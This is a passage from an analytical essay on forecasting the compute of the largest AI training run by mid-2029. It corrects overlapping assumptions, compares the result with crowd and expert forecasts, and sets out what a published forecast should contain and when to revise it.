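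The forecaster can remove the overlap by deleting either the regime change or the slower members. Deleting the regime change raises the bottom of the band by a factor of two and changes little else. Deleting the slower members raises the median to 10^29.26. Halving the slower members' share of the pool, from 38% to 19%, would still count some of the slowdown twice.

The regime-change distribution is also centred too low for the breaks it is supposed to represent. In the simulation, a slowdown starts on a random date and lowers the record to 10^28.9 on average. The distribution's assumed centre is 10^28.5, even though it also covers speed-ups. That centre would suit a forecaster who expects growth to fall well below 2.5x a year, or who thinks the change has already happened.

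Starting all the member forecasts from Grok 4 creates an error in the opposite direction, because the record has since fallen below every one of them. By October 2026, even the 2.5x path had reached 1.6×10^27 FLOP, well above the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

Suppose the forecaster starts again from 10^27 FLOP in December 2026. The members' medians become 28.8, 28.3 and 28.0, and the regime-change scenario, with the same average growth as before, centres on 28.2. With unchanged spreads, the band falls to 27.4 to 29.2 and the median to 28.3. If the forecaster also drops the slower members, the band is 27.5 to 29.3 and the median is 28.65, almost the same as in the original forecast.

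The two errors roughly cancel at the median, so we would keep 10^28.7 as the central forecast. This is partly luck, because the forecast's slow-growth members happen to compensate for leaving out the slow growth since Grok 4. The upper half of the forecast is less secure, since correcting both errors lowers the chance of exceeding 10^29 FLOP from 35% to 26%. If an undisclosed run has kept pace with the 5x trend, starting from Grok 4 was right and that chance should be much higher.

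### Crowd and expert forecasts

The best crowd forecast to compare with is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about a 10^27 FLOP training run before June 2027. *Forecasted Questions* reports a mid-December 2025 consensus of 81% for a US developer and 55% for a non-US one, so the chance that at least one developer trains such a model is at least 81%.

The worked forecast gives a 96% chance of passing 10^27 FLOP by the same date. After 23 months of growth from Grok 4, the members have medians of 28.0, 27.7 and 27.5. Their standard deviation falls from 0.4 to 0.28 over this shorter period, because a random walk's spread grows with the square root of time. The break formula gives a 24% chance of a regime change in that time, and the stipulated distribution, scaled to the same period, has a centre of 27.6 and a standard deviation of 0.43.

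The crowd thus gave up to a 19% chance that no such run would happen, compared with our 4%. GPT-6 Astra came more than a year after Grok 4, and its estimated training compute is still just short of the line. This suggests that the crowd's caution was sensible, and that either the random walk's spread is too narrow over two years or the Grok 4 starting value is too high.

Some of the difference may come from the rules. The RAND Forecasting Initiative uses developers' own statements first and Epoch AI's estimates otherwise, whatever confidence rating Epoch AI gives them. The organisers would void the question if a model published before it opened turned out to have passed 10^27 FLOP, so the 81% is conditional on no earlier model having done so.

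We would use the RAND probability only as a check. It is for a date two years too early, and one probability does not determine a distribution. For example, a median of 10^27.35 with a standard deviation of 0.4 and a median of 10^27.9 with a standard deviation of 1 both give 81%. The forecasters also read Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 in the question's background, so their errors probably overlap with ours.

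Small crowds can be much less useful. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), a page of forecasting questions, includes one about the gap in FLOP between the largest models from non-authoritarian and authoritarian countries on 1 January 2030. The median of 24 forecasters was 2.6×10^25 FLOP, with a range from 5.4×10^24 to 2.7×10^26. If the leading model used only as much compute as Grok 4, a gap that small would require the other side's largest model to use 95% as much. If the leading model used more, that percentage would have to be even higher. The forecast is probably out of date, and a forecaster who pooled it without working out what it implied would add its error to the combined forecast.

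Expert opinion is closer to the worked forecast. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, an online discussion, includes a prediction that models with 100 to 400 times the compute of the best models deployed at the time of the discussion will probably arrive in 2029 to 2031, after which funding for larger training systems will mostly level off. With Grok 4 as the baseline, that range is 5×10^28 to 2×10^29 FLOP, in the upper half of our band; with a 10^26 FLOP model, it is 10^28 to 4×10^28 FLOP, in the lower half. Forecasters therefore need a stated baseline before they can pool this prediction with others.

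In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov argues that funding cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Otherwise, he expects that repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050. A slowdown starting around 2029 would hardly affect a July 2029 record, but his argument is a reason to expect the trend to change soon afterward and not to extend our band into the 2030s.

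Applied to the running example, Epoch AI's spending scenarios have central values ranging from 1.5×10^28 to 2.4×10^29 FLOP. Our forecast puts about 25% of its probability below that range and 20% above it. That seems reasonable, because the central values leave out the scatter of individual runs and many kinds of disruption.

An outside forecast should enter the pool only if it covers the same quantity and date, gives at least a median and a range, and uses evidence that the forecasts already in the pool do not. A survey of chip buyers about their plans for 2029 could qualify. With equal weights, a fourth forecast would receive 14% of the total.

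Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra used over 50 million times as much compute as GPT-1 did in 2018, which is growth of about 9x a year. Extending that rate from GPT-6 Astra gives roughly 4×10^29 FLOP in July 2029. This extrapolation is new, but it doesn't qualify for the forecast because much of the growth was OpenAI catching up with the frontier. AlphaGo Zero had already used about 8,000 times as much compute as GPT-1 by 2017.

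A forecaster's past accuracy also matters, where it is known. Epoch AI helped analyse a 2025 AI Digest survey in which people forecast a year of AI progress. A good score on that survey would be some reason to trust a person's forecast of next year's models, but a much weaker reason to trust their forecast of compute four years ahead.

### What to publish

A band without its inputs is impossible to score fairly or to update. For this forecast, the published version should contain:

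- the target: the largest single run, with post-training included and all numerical precisions counted equally;
- the data date: December 2026, with Grok 4 as the start and a note that GPT-6 Astra may hold the record;
- the member forecasts: each growth rate, its source, and the stipulated standard deviation of 0.4;
- the weights: 0.19 for each member and 0.43 for the regime change;
- the regime-change assumption: the count of two breaks, the centre of 28.5 and the standard deviation of 0.9;
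- the resolution source: a developer's statement if there is one, otherwise Epoch AI's estimate on 1 July 2029, with a named substitute in case Epoch AI stops publishing.

The forecast should also include the full set of quantiles, because readers cannot work out the probability of exceeding a 10^28 FLOP threshold from the ends of the band alone.

The resolution source needs the most care, because a forecast that depends on one institution's announcement can fail for reasons unrelated to compute. Metaculus asked whether the US government would deem a model to have passed 10^26 FLOP, and the community put the probability at 90%. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked the executive order containing the government's 10^26 FLOP reporting rule.

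Another drawback of relying on Epoch AI is that its estimates are so rough. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, argues that companies already have the figures and could publish them at once. Ritchie adds that they have to know them for regulatory reporting. But a reader commenting on her article notes that companies could count FLOP in different ways, so a developer's figure should be accepted only if the developer specifies which operations it includes.

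### When to revise

A new record should change the forecast's starting point immediately. It should also change the weights, using a rule the forecaster can publish in advance. The three members predict records of 10^28.1, 10^27.7 and 10^27.5 FLOP by July 2027. Suppose the error around each prediction, including measurement error and the timing of new records, has a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. If the record is then 1.5×10^27 FLOP, Bayes' rule cuts the 5x member's share of the pool from 33% to 12%. If it is 1.25×10^28 FLOP, that share rises only to 45%, because such a record could still occur by chance if one of the slower forecasts were right.

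New disclosures could arrive sooner. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's loss chart includes three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026. An estimate for any of them might change the forecast's starting point. If a developer publishes a figure for one model, forecasters might also learn that estimates for its other models are wrong in the same direction.

Construction will become a better guide to the top of the band during 2027. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. A new site would therefore have to be under construction by about September 2026 to host a nine-month run ending in July 2029, or by about February 2027 to host a 100-day run ending then. If the sites under construction in spring 2027 could not together perform 10^29.7 operations in nine months, the forecaster should lower the top of the band unless builders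 have become much faster.

The slowest member should change with chip sales. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* gives the current rate of 2.5x a year, and several quarters of growth near 3.3x a year would raise that member's median to about 10^28.8. Evidence that training runs have stopped getting longer would favour the 3.2x member, unless developers compensate by building clusters faster or spreading training over more of them, as Epoch AI notes they could.

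Safety measures are harder to translate into a number. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed reinforcement learning runs to improve safety. We would not change the forecast for a temporary delay. We would raise the weight on a regime change and lower its centre if there were a binding limit on compute, or if slower training persisted into the next generation of models. Kaplan says he is eager to collaborate on shared measures for pacing, but an agreement on what to measure would not by itself limit anyone's largest run.
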